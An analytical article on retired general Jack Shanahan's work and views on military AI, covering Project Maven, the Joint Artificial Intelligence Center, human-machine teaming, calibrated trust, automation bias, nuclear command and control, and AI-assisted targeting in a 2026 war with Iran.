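# Jack Shanahan on human-machine teaming, calibrated trust and AI literacy for commanders

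## Jack Shanahan's work on military AI

John N.T. "Jack" Shanahan is a retired United States Air Force lieutenant general who set up and led two Pentagon organizations to put artificial intelligence (AI) into military use. Project Maven, which began in 2017, applied AI to drone video. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which he directed from 2018 to 2020, tried to spread the technology across the armed forces. Since retiring, he has written, testified and advised on how people and AI systems should share military work, especially on what people need to know about a machine before relying on it.

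Shanahan came to AI from flying and intelligence rather than computing. The official biography attached to his 2019 Senate testimony, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, lists a chemistry degree, a commission in 1984 and more than 2,800 hours as a navigator, mostly in fighters. He later commanded a command and control wing and then the 25th Air Force, where he led 30,000 people in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. At the Council on Foreign Relations' June 2026 panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, he recalled delivering weapons from fighter aircraft and, years later, being responsible for the squadrons that prepared the Air Force's targets. In August 2015 he moved to the Pentagon office for defense intelligence that later took on Maven. His 36-year career ended in 2020.

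### Project Maven

By 2017 American drones were collecting far more video than anyone could watch. Shanahan said that autumn that analysts stared at screens for 6 to 11 hours at a time, and he compared their work to that of photographic interpreters in the Second World War (AIwire, 2017). Analysts typically typed what they spotted into a spreadsheet by hand, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017). Gregory Allen (2017) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that even a team working around the clock could get through only a fraction of one drone's data, and nobody ever looked at most of what the sensors recorded.

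Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created Maven with a memo of April 26, 2017, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. He asked first for computer vision, software that finds and identifies objects in images, and made whoever held Shanahan's post the project's director. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor ran the project day to day. The journalist Katrina Manson, interviewed in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, credits Cukor with "the real doing of it." Drone video was a cautious place to start. Allen reports that outside experts had advised the Pentagon to pick a narrow problem with plenty of data, where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would not be a disaster.

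People labeled objects by hand in more than 150,000 images, and engineers used the labeled images to train the software's neural networks, programs that learn to recognize patterns from examples. Cukor said the team was concentrating on 38 classes of object, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*.

Video from a small ScanEagle drone went to a computer on the ground. Software there drew a box around each thing it recognized, such as a person, car or building, labeled it and tracked its movement. The screen also showed a confidence level for each label. Minotaur, a separate Navy and Marine Corps program, then calculated the object's coordinates and placed it on a map, which analysts had previously done by hand. Finally, the analyst checked the label and corrected it if it was wrong, and the team used those corrections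 to help improve the software.

The first units received Maven in December 2017. It identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in the first days and about 80 percent a little over a week later, after six rounds of refinement, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). Shanahan blamed the poor start on differences between the training footage and the area where the drones were flying, which might have more scrub, fewer buildings or animals that did not appear in the footage.

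Richard Shultz and General Richard Clarke, who then headed US Special Operations Command, give a less favorable account in the Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War*. They put early accuracy at around 50 percent, with many false detections, and report that the software struggled to tell men, women and children apart. The two accounts' figures may describe different units or weeks. Neither account separates objects that the software mislabeled from objects that it missed. The difference matters because an analyst can see a wrong label on the screen and correct it, but can catch a missed truck only by continuing to watch the video.

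Shanahan had worried about a different problem. In *Interview with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan* (2018), which the military journal *Over the Horizon* recorded a few weeks before the deployment, he predicted that analysts would at first keep staring at screens even where the algorithms were already working "perfectly well." He expected them to adapt, as pilots had adapted to head-up displays. He also said the first algorithms would be imperfect, and this prediction turned out to be more accurate. The software was wrong between a fifth and a half of the time, so analysts had good reason to keep watching the screen.

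### What kind of system Maven was

Early Maven was a decision-support system, software that gives a person information or options but leaves the decision to that person. It fed into command and control, the authority a commander exercises over forces, together with the people, procedures and equipment used to exercise it. After Maven drew a box around a truck, an analyst still had to report the truck, a commander had to decide what to do about it, and someone had to pass on the order. Maven sped up the beginning of that sequence, and commanders kept their authority.

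Shanahan explained this to OTH using the "OODA loop," a standard military model that divides a decision into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. He wanted AI to speed up observing and orienting. Deciding and acting might or might not go faster, and he thought the commander should still choose the pace.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, as long as they need no further input to attack, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Shanahan draws the line at independent target selection, so he counts a weapon that finds its own target as autonomous, but not a missile that flies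 to coordinates chosen by a person.

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and two senior reviews of such weapons, one before development and one before fielding. It does not ban them, as Shanahan reminded the Council on Foreign Relations audience, though people often assume it does. These rules may change. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defense secretary in a letter how he would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego (2026)).

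The distinction between decision support and weapons is also less clear than the definitions imply. A system that finds targets, ranks them and submits them for approval does much of the selecting, even if a person makes the final decision. CSIS discusses treating a whole "kill chain," the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

Shanahan describes Maven's goal as human-machine teaming, in which people and AI systems divide a task so that each does the part it does better. Machines would scan the video, and people would supply reasoning and context. He took the idea partly from Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer and later argued that a strong player and a machine, combined through a good process, have better chances than either alone.

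Maven's leaders did not quite agree on what the division of labor was for. Shanahan told OTH that nobody had shown a saving in personnel, and that he wanted analysts to have more time to think, consider contrary views and do harder analysis. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, which would leave less of the saved time for reflection. By June 2026 Shanahan was no longer sure that AI would give targeting staff more time for review, because the pressure to "do more, do more, do more" had become so intense.

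### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and after

Shanahan became the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, or JAIC, in December 2018, six months after the Pentagon ordered its creation. The center's job was to help the whole department do what Maven had done as a single project, and most of its early work had little to do with combat. Shanahan told senators in March 2019 that one project would forecast mechanical faults, beginning with H-60 helicopters, a second would help responders to wildfires and hurricanes, and a third would detect intruders in military networks. A fourth, on perception, included Maven's work. He wanted these projects to leave behind shared data, software tools and cloud computing that later ones could reuse.

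He described both organizations as "AI startups inside the Department of Defense" to the Sandhills Sentinel, a North Carolina news site, in 2025. The JAIC coordinated all Pentagon AI projects above $15 million a year, but it did not control their execution or the armed services' AI funding. Shanahan counts the department's ethical principles for AI, which the defense secretary signed during Shanahan's tenure, among the work he is proudest of. The JAIC also produced an AI education strategy in 2020.

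In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*, submitted to a Senate forum in December 2023, Shanahan credited the Defense Department with "demonstrable progress" but said it still struggled to take AI projects beyond small scale. One technical reason was that Maven and the JAIC had often added AI to older systems as a "sidecar," which could work only up to a point. Shultz and Clarke also report that the algorithms fitted badly into existing systems, and that the Maven team had to bring in a commercial vendor to supply a better interface. Shanahan concluded that poor interface design, which the military had long put up with as an annoyance, would become a "debilitating condition" once people had to work continuously with AI. By December 2023, the Pentagon had merged the JAIC with two other offices to form the Chief Digital and AI Office.

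Since retiring, Shanahan has held fellowships at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies. He sits on an Institute for Security and Technology committee on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. He has also taken part in unofficial US-Chinese talks on AI, the subject of CNAS's *Jack Shanahan* (2026). He works as a consultant and serves on defense and intelligence advisory boards.

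### Four stages of military AI

Maven's software did little more than recognize objects. In *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy*, a 2025 paper for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy institute, Shanahan places the software at the first of four stages.

| Stage | What the system does | Shanahan's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Detects and identifies objects and patterns | 2017, with Project Maven |
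| Context | Combines perception with language and early generative AI to give a fuller picture of the situation | From roughly 2020 |
| Reasoning | Draws inferences and weighs options | Under way in 2025 |
| Agency | Starts and carries out actions toward goals that people have defined, with minimal supervision | 2026 and beyond |

Suppose a drone films a truck. At the perception stage, the software puts a box around the truck. A system with context might connect the truck to a written report of a weapons delivery in the same district. A system that can reason might list what the truck could be doing there and recommend watching it for another hour. An agent might redirect the drone to follow the truck without human approval, because someone had given it the goal of tracking deliveries.

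At each step, the person's contribution comes earlier. The Maven analyst could correct a label after seeing it, while someone supervising an agent has to decide beforehand what it should pursue and where it must stop, and may learn of a mistake only from its effects. Shanahan notes that the guidance people give "upstream" will have physical consequences downstream.

The dates are approximate and reflect what the technology can do, not whether any armed force has tested it well enough to depend on it. A later stage also does not replace an earlier one. The Maven Smart System, the much larger descendant of the 2017 project, draws on about 170 sources of information and incorporates Claude, Anthropic's language model, but Shanahan says that object detection, classification and tracking remain at its core. He thinks it is fair to ask how much of the rest is AI and how much is ordinary data fusion.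 The system has nonetheless spread widely. US forces used it in the 2026 war against Iran, and *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis tools.

Shanahan does not think a new capability should be used everywhere just because it exists. In a statement that the AI critic Gary Marcus reprinted as *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*, he called it "ludicrous" even to suggest putting any current language model in a fully autonomous lethal weapon.

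### Three connected claims

Shanahan makes three main claims about how armed forces should use AI, all of which appear in some form in his 2023 testimony. The first is that AI should help people make better-informed decisions, and that systems acting on their own, potentially with weapons, should do so under conditions people have defined. The second is that people should rely on a system only as far as its tested performance warrants, which researchers call calibrated trust. The third is that everyone in the armed forces, from recruits to generals, needs AI education for as long as they serve.

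Human-machine teaming depends on calibrated trust and AI literacy. An analyst who accepts every box on the Maven screen, perhaps through automation bias, is no longer deciding anything, while one who rechecks every frame gets no benefit from the software. To avoid both problems, the analyst has to know where the software tends to fail, for instance in a landscape unlike the one in its training footage. Testing can uncover such failures, but the analyst also needs the education to understand them and enough practice to recognize them during a mission.

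## Using AI to assist commanders

In his December 2023 testimony, Shanahan said that using AI to help people make better-informed decisions would require the armed forces to redesign the interfaces between people and machines and reconsider which of them does what. That meant changing how engineers build systems, how people train with them and how the systems adapt when a person steps in. He warned that AI would not remove the uncertainty of war, but said it could give one side an advantage: "The proverbial military genius who uses AI effectively is likely to defeat" the genius who does not. This claim compares two equally talented commanders, one of whom uses AI well, so it does not imply that AI would make an ordinary commander a match for a gifted one.

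In his 2025 lifecycle paper, Shanahan ranks three ways AI is useful: augmentation, acceleration and automation, "generally in that order." He does not define the terms, but the earlier example of a drone filming a truck can illustrate them. Connecting the truck to a report of a weapons delivery is augmentation, because the commander learns something new. Making that connection in seconds instead of the hour an analyst would need is acceleration. Redirecting the drone to follow the truck without asking anyone is automation. The ranking is a practitioner's judgment, and he offers no data for it.

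Shanahan expects the human share of the work to vary with the type of mission, the tempo of the battle, the domain (land, sea, air, space or cyberspace) and the maturity of the technology. For instance, an officer planning next month's fuel deliveries has time to question every AI recommendation, while the crew of a ship under missile attack may not.

### Where AI fits into a decision

Shanahan (2024) makes the argument most fully in *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI*, where "C2" stands for command and control. He builds it around the OODA loop, the four-step model he had used to explain Maven. The American military theorist John Boyd devised the model. In the orient step, a commander works out what new information means, given what is already known about the enemy and the situation. The results of acting become new observations, so the steps repeat. A side that completes the loop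 faster can leave its opponent responding to a situation that has already changed.

Shanahan still expects AI to help most with observing and orienting. He argues that good command depends heavily on context, and that AI can draw on more information, from more sources, than a staff could read. He thinks people should have this fuller picture before they make a command decision or approve an autonomous system to act. He values speed mainly as a way to adapt better than the enemy while disrupting the enemy's decisions. He expects any such advantage to be relative and temporary.

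Shanahan also argues that AI in command and control is worth having only if outcomes in peacetime, crisis and war are "significantly better" than they would have been in the same circumstances without it. The improvement has to justify the time and money spent, as well as the loss of whatever the military could have bought instead, such as older technology that already works. He worries that an AI "gold rush" will push people to apply AI to poorly defined problems, and would reserve it for problems that traditional tools cannot solve.

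This standard is demanding, and it is hard to apply because nobody fights the same battle twice. Exercises and wargames come closest to a controlled comparison, and Shanahan asks for many more of them. He does not say how large an improvement would count as significant. His baseline is people working without AI, and he does not ask whether the AI system would have done better alone.

### Three versions of 2035

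Shanahan then describes three possible futures for the US military, written as though looking back from 2035.

In the "revolution" scenario, the Pentagon has largely finished modernizing its data and networks. Commanders choose among options AI prepared across every domain, and personal AI assistants speed up decisions in even the smallest units. The force has adopted "Mosaic warfare," a concept in which people command while machines control the rapid assembly and reassembly of many small units. Because everyone understands the situation better, senior officers can rely more on mission command, telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. China is deterred from invading Taiwan.

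"Regression" begins with familiar bureaucratic failures, including unstable funding, incompatible systems and neglected data. Poorly trained personnel then come to trust AI too much. Models built on different data give headquarters and troops in the field contradictory guidance. Officials in Washington can see every unit and keep interfering, while small units, seeing the same picture, overestimate how well they understand the wider campaign. Personal AI assistants reinforce their users' biases and omit crucial information about China's plans. When the models begin to fail, there are few backups, and the United States loses the "Second Battle of the South China Sea."

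In "evolution," the same battle ends in an American victory, though not because of a breakthrough. The Pentagon has funded its data and networks, connected AI to older equipment and run years of exercises, some of which failed. Its capabilities are well short of revolutionary, but its officers have learned to practice mission command more effectively.

He thinks evolution is the most likely of the three scenarios, mainly because of history. He argues that no technology has transformed war by itself. A technology's effect depends on how it spreads, how it works with older systems and whether armed forces reorganize around it, all of which takes time. He considers a single revolutionary AI discovery unlikely in any given decade, and he thinks most optimistic forecasts depend on "a series of consecutive miracles." But evolution is not assured, since it requires a decade of good decisions. He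 does not dismiss the other two scenarios, and he gives no probabilities.

Shanahan's scenarios are more useful as lists of causes than as forecasts. He assigns each one its military result, so the victory in "evolution" is no evidence that the reforms would produce it. General-purpose AI has also reached the battlefield sooner than he expected. In 2024 he predicted that narrow, single-purpose AI would predominate for several years, but by the end of February 2026 US Central Command was using the general-purpose model Claude to help generate and prioritize targets, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). The Pentagon itself has been about as slow as he feared. The same article reports that it missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

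### Acting under conditions set beforehand

Shanahan's position goes beyond using AI to augment rather than replace people. In his 2024 paper, he quotes Robert Work's 2016 assurance that AI would only empower people and would not make independent decisions to use lethal force. But even Shanahan's most favorable scenario includes autonomous systems, including lethal ones, that act within limits people have set. He ends the paper by predicting that command will depend on a changing mix of "human-only, machine-only, and integrated human-machine teams."

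The lifecycle paper distinguishes decision-support systems, almost all of which will keep some human oversight, from certain weapons that could have irreversible effects "with limited or no human intervention after release." For such a weapon, the human decision comes before launch, when a commander might specify an area, a period of time and a type of target. The weapon would then search and attack within those limits. Commanders may be unable to recall, divert or neutralize it, and Shanahan wants them to know in advance whether they can.

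A commander can look at a particular truck before approving a strike on it, but a commander releasing an autonomous weapon has to predict everything it might meet, including a bus that drives into the area ten minutes later. Shanahan acknowledges part of this difficulty. He warns that systems reacting in milliseconds could bypass the slower human checks that prevent accidental escalation, and he calls it impossible to make machines ethical. But he leaves it to the Pentagon to determine where delegating the use of force becomes unethical.

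Shanahan holds that the decision to launch nuclear weapons must remain with humans. He also rejects current language models for fully autonomous lethal weapons, but that objection is based on what the technology can do today.

### What experiments show about combining people and AI

The best general evidence on whether people and AI work well together comes from outside the military. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

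The same three researchers published a follow-up on generative AI in October 2026 (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents found and screened the studies and extracted the data. Almost none of the studies had appeared in the first review, but the pattern was the same.

| | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
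| Evidence | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the stronger of the two, person or AI, would have done better alone. Shanahan's test requires only the first result. That is a reasonable standard when law, ethics or safety rules out leaving a task to a machine, as the 2024 review notes. But a person and an AI system together are not necessarily more accurate than the AI system alone.

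Whether combining people with AI improves performance depends largely on which is better at the task alone. In the 2024 review, the combination outperformed both when people were stronger alone (+0.46) and fell short of the AI when the AI was stronger (−0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73 percent of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, and the two together were right 69 percent of the time. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 percent and the two together reached 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine.

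In more than 95 percent of the systems in that review, the AI gave input and a person made the final choice. A commander who approves targets from the Maven Smart System is in much the same position. If AI becomes better than people at recognizing a certain kind of target, a human approval step could make that judgment less accurate. There may still be other good reasons to keep the step, such as legal responsibility or information about the situation that the person has and the software lacks.

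Shanahan's call to rethink roles has more support. Only three experiments in the 2024 review gave people and AI separate parts of a task, too few to draw a conclusion. In the 2026 review, dividing the work was associated with better results against both baselines, although the researchers call this analysis exploratory and say it does not establish a cause. The findings on interfaces are mixed. In the 2024 review, neither showing people the AI's confidence level, as Maven's screen did in 2017, nor giving them explanations made a significant difference on average. In the 2026 review, however, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

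Neither review settles the question for war, and the claim about the military genius remains untested. The participants in the first review included doctors, students and people doing paid tasks online, and results varied greatly between experiments. It also left out tasks that people or AI could not do alone, so it would not cover watching all of the military's drone video, which people could not do alone. In the 2026 review, researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the AI agents' work.

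### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Patricia Brennan, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, writes in the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and that the tempo was more than double that at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

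Commanders were enthusiastic about AI's speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that AI had cut some work from hours or days to seconds. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that intelligence about threats now reached cockpits in two or three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes. The second example is close to Shanahan's ideal, because the crew learns of a danger sooner and still decides how to respond.

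It is much less clear whether people had time to check the targets. A thousand targets in a day works out at one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each, because many teams could have worked at once and may have reviewed some of the targets before the war. None of these accounts gives the most useful figures, which would be the review time per target and the share of AI-suggested targets that people rejected.

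Witnesses told Congress on September 16, 2026, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. This appears to have been the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, where the witnesses included representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Their warning about what could happen when approval becomes a formality did not establish how much time reviewers in the Iran war actually had.

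Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, one of the commission's witnesses, was more definite in November. He told Newsweek that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). He gave no figures either, but his concern fits with Shanahan's doubt, in June, that targeting staff would get to spend the time AI saved them on review.

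A strike on a girls' elementary school in Minab on the first day of the war, the deadliest known mistake of the conflict, has become central to this argument. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organizations. O'Connor relays reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but as of late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. More than 120 House Democrats had asked the defense secretary about AI's role in the strike, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*. No public evidence yet shows that AI selected the school or caused the error.

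Shanahan's test requires significantly better outcomes, so speed alone does not meet it. Cooper says US forces achieved their military objectives in under 40 days. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the pace and number of strikes with progress toward victory. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards." Nobody can know how the war would have gone without AI, but the military could at least study what its strikes did.

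Congress has considered two responses. A House committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would extend the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The change would bring some decision-support software under rules written for weapons. Ansari's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would require a report on how the military used AI to plan, carry out and evaluate its strikes on Iran.

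### Whether AI changes the judgment it assists

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that AI "reconstitutes rather than merely augments" command judgment, because it changes the conditions in which officers develop and use it. They reject the assumption behind everything so far, that a commander has good judgment and AI adds to it. Their main concern is what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what matters. Officers acquire it largely by making difficult decisions themselves.

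They describe three ways in which AI could erode this ability. Automation bias makes commanders habitually defer to the machine. Reliance on similar models makes everyone's thinking more alike, so fewer people notice a surprise or a deception. Political and ethical choices become hidden in the software's design. For example, a targeting program might contain a setting for how much risk to civilians is acceptable, and the commander using it might never learn who chose the setting.

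Their evidence is weaker than their theory. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis, apparently the one by Vaccaro and colleagues, for the claim that the benefit of combining people with AI declines as soon as operators stop verifying its output. That review discusses overreliance as a possible problem, but it did not measure whether people checked the AI's output. Short experiments also don't show what ten years of working with AI does to an officer.

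Shanahan has a partial answer. His regression scenario includes automation bias, assistants that reinforce their users' blind spots and junior officers who lose the habit of exercising judgment, so he does not regard AI as a neutral accelerator. He also points out that unaided judgment has a poor record. Military history is full of commanders who trusted their instincts over better information, and he warns against underestimating human "fallibility, fear, ego, and hubris." On hidden choices, he wants legal and ethical review before development begins and a framework for the commanders who will answer for how they use these systems. That could reveal some of the choices, provided the commanders are told about them.

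Shanahan says less about how judgment forms. His testimony describes a military genius who already has the talent before using AI, whereas Brittain-Hale and Soldaat ask where the next genius will come from. Shanahan expects future officers to be as creative with AI as their predecessors were with earlier technology, perhaps creative enough to revive the art of planning campaigns. He does not explain how they would learn to work without AI. In his regression scenario, the AI systems fail in the middle of a war, and officers who had always planned with them would suddenly have to manage on their own.

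## Matching trust to what a system can do

Officers who work with AI every day need to know when not to trust it. Researchers studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before modern AI, and John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) remains a standard account. They describe trust as the attitude that a machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person has something to lose. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Too much trust leads people to rely on a machine where it is likely to fail, and too little leads them to turn down useful help. Lee and See add that trust should be specific. For example, an analyst might reasonably trust a program to label trucks but not people, or to label both in clear weather but neither in fog.

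Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, such as a "truck" label on a vehicle that the video shows is a bus. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it.

In his lifecycle paper, Shanahan uses plainer language than the researchers' "calibrated trust." He writes that operators need "sufficient confidence" in a system before deciding whether, and how much, to rely on it. He does use "automation bias," defining it as a tendency to over-trust machines, especially in a crisis. He tends to treat trust and reliance as one thing, but Lee and See distinguish them because trust is only one influence on what people do. For example, a targeting officer short of time may rely on software he or she doesn't trust at all.

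### Why the same detector deserves different trust

In an invented example, a detector finds 90 percent of targets and wrongly flags 5 percent of other objects. It examines 1,000 objects in a quiet district, where 1 percent are targets, and 1,000 near the front line, where 30 percent are.

| | Quiet district | Front line |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 10 | 300 |
| Targets flagged | 9 | 270 |
| Other objects wrongly flagged | about 50 | 35 |
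| Share of alerts that are right | about 15% | about 89% |
| Targets missed | 1 | 30 |
| Share of unflagged objects that are targets | about 0.1% | about 4% |

The machine is identical in both places, but in the quiet district roughly six of every seven alerts are wrong because there are so many harmless objects for it to flag by mistake. An operator who had learned to trust its alerts at the front and then moved to the quiet district would make many errors of commission.

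The lack of an alert, by contrast, is more reliable in the quiet district, where an unflagged object is almost certainly harmless. At the front, about one in 23 unflagged objects is a target. So the operator at the front can trust the alerts more but should worry more about missed targets.

This also means that one accuracy figure from a test range is a poor guide. If half the objects on the range are targets, the alerts will seem very reliable, but a crew that takes the system to a quiet district will find them less so. The example also understates the problem because it keeps the error rates fixed. Maven's early trouble with unfamiliar terrain suggests that they would change as well.

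### False confidence in a nuclear crisis

Shanahan's most detailed warning about misplaced trust concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) welcomes that agreement but thinks it distracts attention from the less obvious danger that a president could personally make the decision using information that AI had distorted.

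Shanahan's argument begins with the many systems that inform the long process leading to a nuclear launch decision. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and far more ordinary sensors, weapons and networks feed into them or could. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into the nuclear systems, but he thought its spread through the neighboring systems was "all but certain." Even Maven's object detection, or a language model that helps a staff define a problem, could influence what leaders later believe.

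Errors can spread from one system to another. To take an example that is not Shanahan's, suppose that image software mistakes fuel trucks for missile launchers. A second program that tracks enemy readiness counts the launchers, and a language model writes a summary saying that readiness is rising. A reader sees what look like three pieces of evidence, but all come from one mistake. Shanahan adds that an enemy could cause such errors deliberately, for instance with a faked video of a leader's statement. He also worries about emergent behavior, meaning unprogrammed results that arise when many models interact.

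Shanahan expects the stress, ambiguity and short deadlines of a crisis to increase automation bias, which makes people less likely to notice a system's mistakes. If a country plans to launch on warning of an attack, its leaders may have only minutes to decide. In a related argument, RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, says that faster warning may leave governments less time to test what a warning means, and that taking a precaution usually requires less confidence than interpreting the other side's intentions. Another government may see that precaution as preparation for war.

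Finally, leaders may not know that AI was involved. They can't adjust their trust in a machine if they think they are reading an analyst's work.

At a minimum, Shanahan wants national security leaders to require an explicit statement whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. He also asks for studies of how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions, covering the most likely routes and the most dangerous ones, and wants senior leaders to see the results before a crisis. He wants teams playing the enemy to attack the systems to find weaknesses. He would place strict limits on AI agents, if they belong in this setting at all, and would accept outright bans where the combined risks are bad enough. He calls exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient, since no simulation captures the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis.

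Disclosure takes little effort and seems clearly worthwhile, but it would solve only part of the problem. Readers who see a note that AI helped with a report still don't know which sentence to doubt. If nearly every report eventually carries such a note, leaders will stop noticing it. The note would be more useful if it described what the AI did and whether anyone checked the result against the original intelligence. The maps of AI's influence are harder to produce and would go out of date whenever someone connected a new tool.

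Shanahan opposes only some uses of AI in the nuclear enterprise. He sees clear value and little risk in using it for warhead safety and scientific work, and he notes that other experts expect better early warning and arms control monitoring to increase stability.

### Language models and over-reliance

Shanahan applied similar reasoning to language models during Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon. The company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on access for all lawful purposes. In a social media post on February 26, 2026, Shanahan called the company's limits "reasonable" and said that language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings" (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic*). He had led Maven when Google's employees protested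 against it in 2018, and he said he sympathized more with Anthropic than he had with Google.

*Here's what smart people are saying about Anthropic's public spat* (2026), a roundup of reactions reposted on a blog, contains a fuller text of the post, including the warning "Over-reliance on them at this stage is a recipe for catastrophe." Shanahan applied this warning to national security use in general, including decision support as well as weapons. Two days later, the United States was at war with Iran and using Claude to help prioritize targets.

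Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thinks the line between decision support and autonomous weapons is weak. A decision-support system often differs from an autonomous weapon in having a person involved, and automation bias is likely to affect that person. She concludes that if Anthropic considers its models too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they are also too unreliable for decision support.

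Khlaaf's argument goes a little too far. A person who catches even half of a system's errors makes it safer than it would be alone, and some staff work, such as summarizing maintenance records, can tolerate errors that targeting can't. But Khlaaf is right to put the burden of proof on those who defend decision support because a person checks the output. They should be able to show how often that person catches a mistake.

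Newer models have since replaced the ones Shanahan judged, so his verdict needs to be tested again. The newer models are better, but that alone does not show that they are ready.

### How Shanahan would earn trust

Shanahan wants people to practice with a system before they decide how far to depend on it. His lifecycle paper calls for more, and more varied, experiments, simulations, exercises and wargames before an autonomous system enters service. Operators should learn its operating limits, how it fails, and when and how to step in. Testers should examine the hardware, software and AI together, because parts that work separately may fail in combination, and the test conditions should be as close as possible to those of the mission. Independent teams should also try to deceive and break the system, because an enemy will try to do the same.

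Shanahan wants the Pentagon to weigh human readiness levels equally with technology readiness levels. Both scales run from 1 to 9. A technology readiness level rates how mature the equipment is, from a basic principle to proven use. A human readiness level rates how ready it is for its users, including whether they can understand the display and notice a failure in time to act. A detector could score highly on the first scale and poorly on the second if it worked well in trials but its warnings were hard to find on a crowded screen. Shanahan says that the military has long made up for poor human readiness with "substantial and sustained human intervention." For this reason, he warns that poor interfaces will become debilitating once people work with AI continuously.

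Another of his rules is "no first use in combat" for advanced AI, especially in weapons. This is hard to follow completely, as Maven's team learned when it found the terrain problem only after units in the field had the software. Finding a problem that late was tolerable in software that labeled video, but it would not be in a weapon. Shanahan also endorses "field to learn," or giving users systems early and improving them from experience. The two rules are compatible if the early users are on exercises, though he does not say this explicitly.

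Shanahan also asks for continuous assessment of how people and machines perform together, and for controls throughout a system's life. Each software update could introduce new faults or change how the system fails, and operators' trust would then be based on a version they no longer have.

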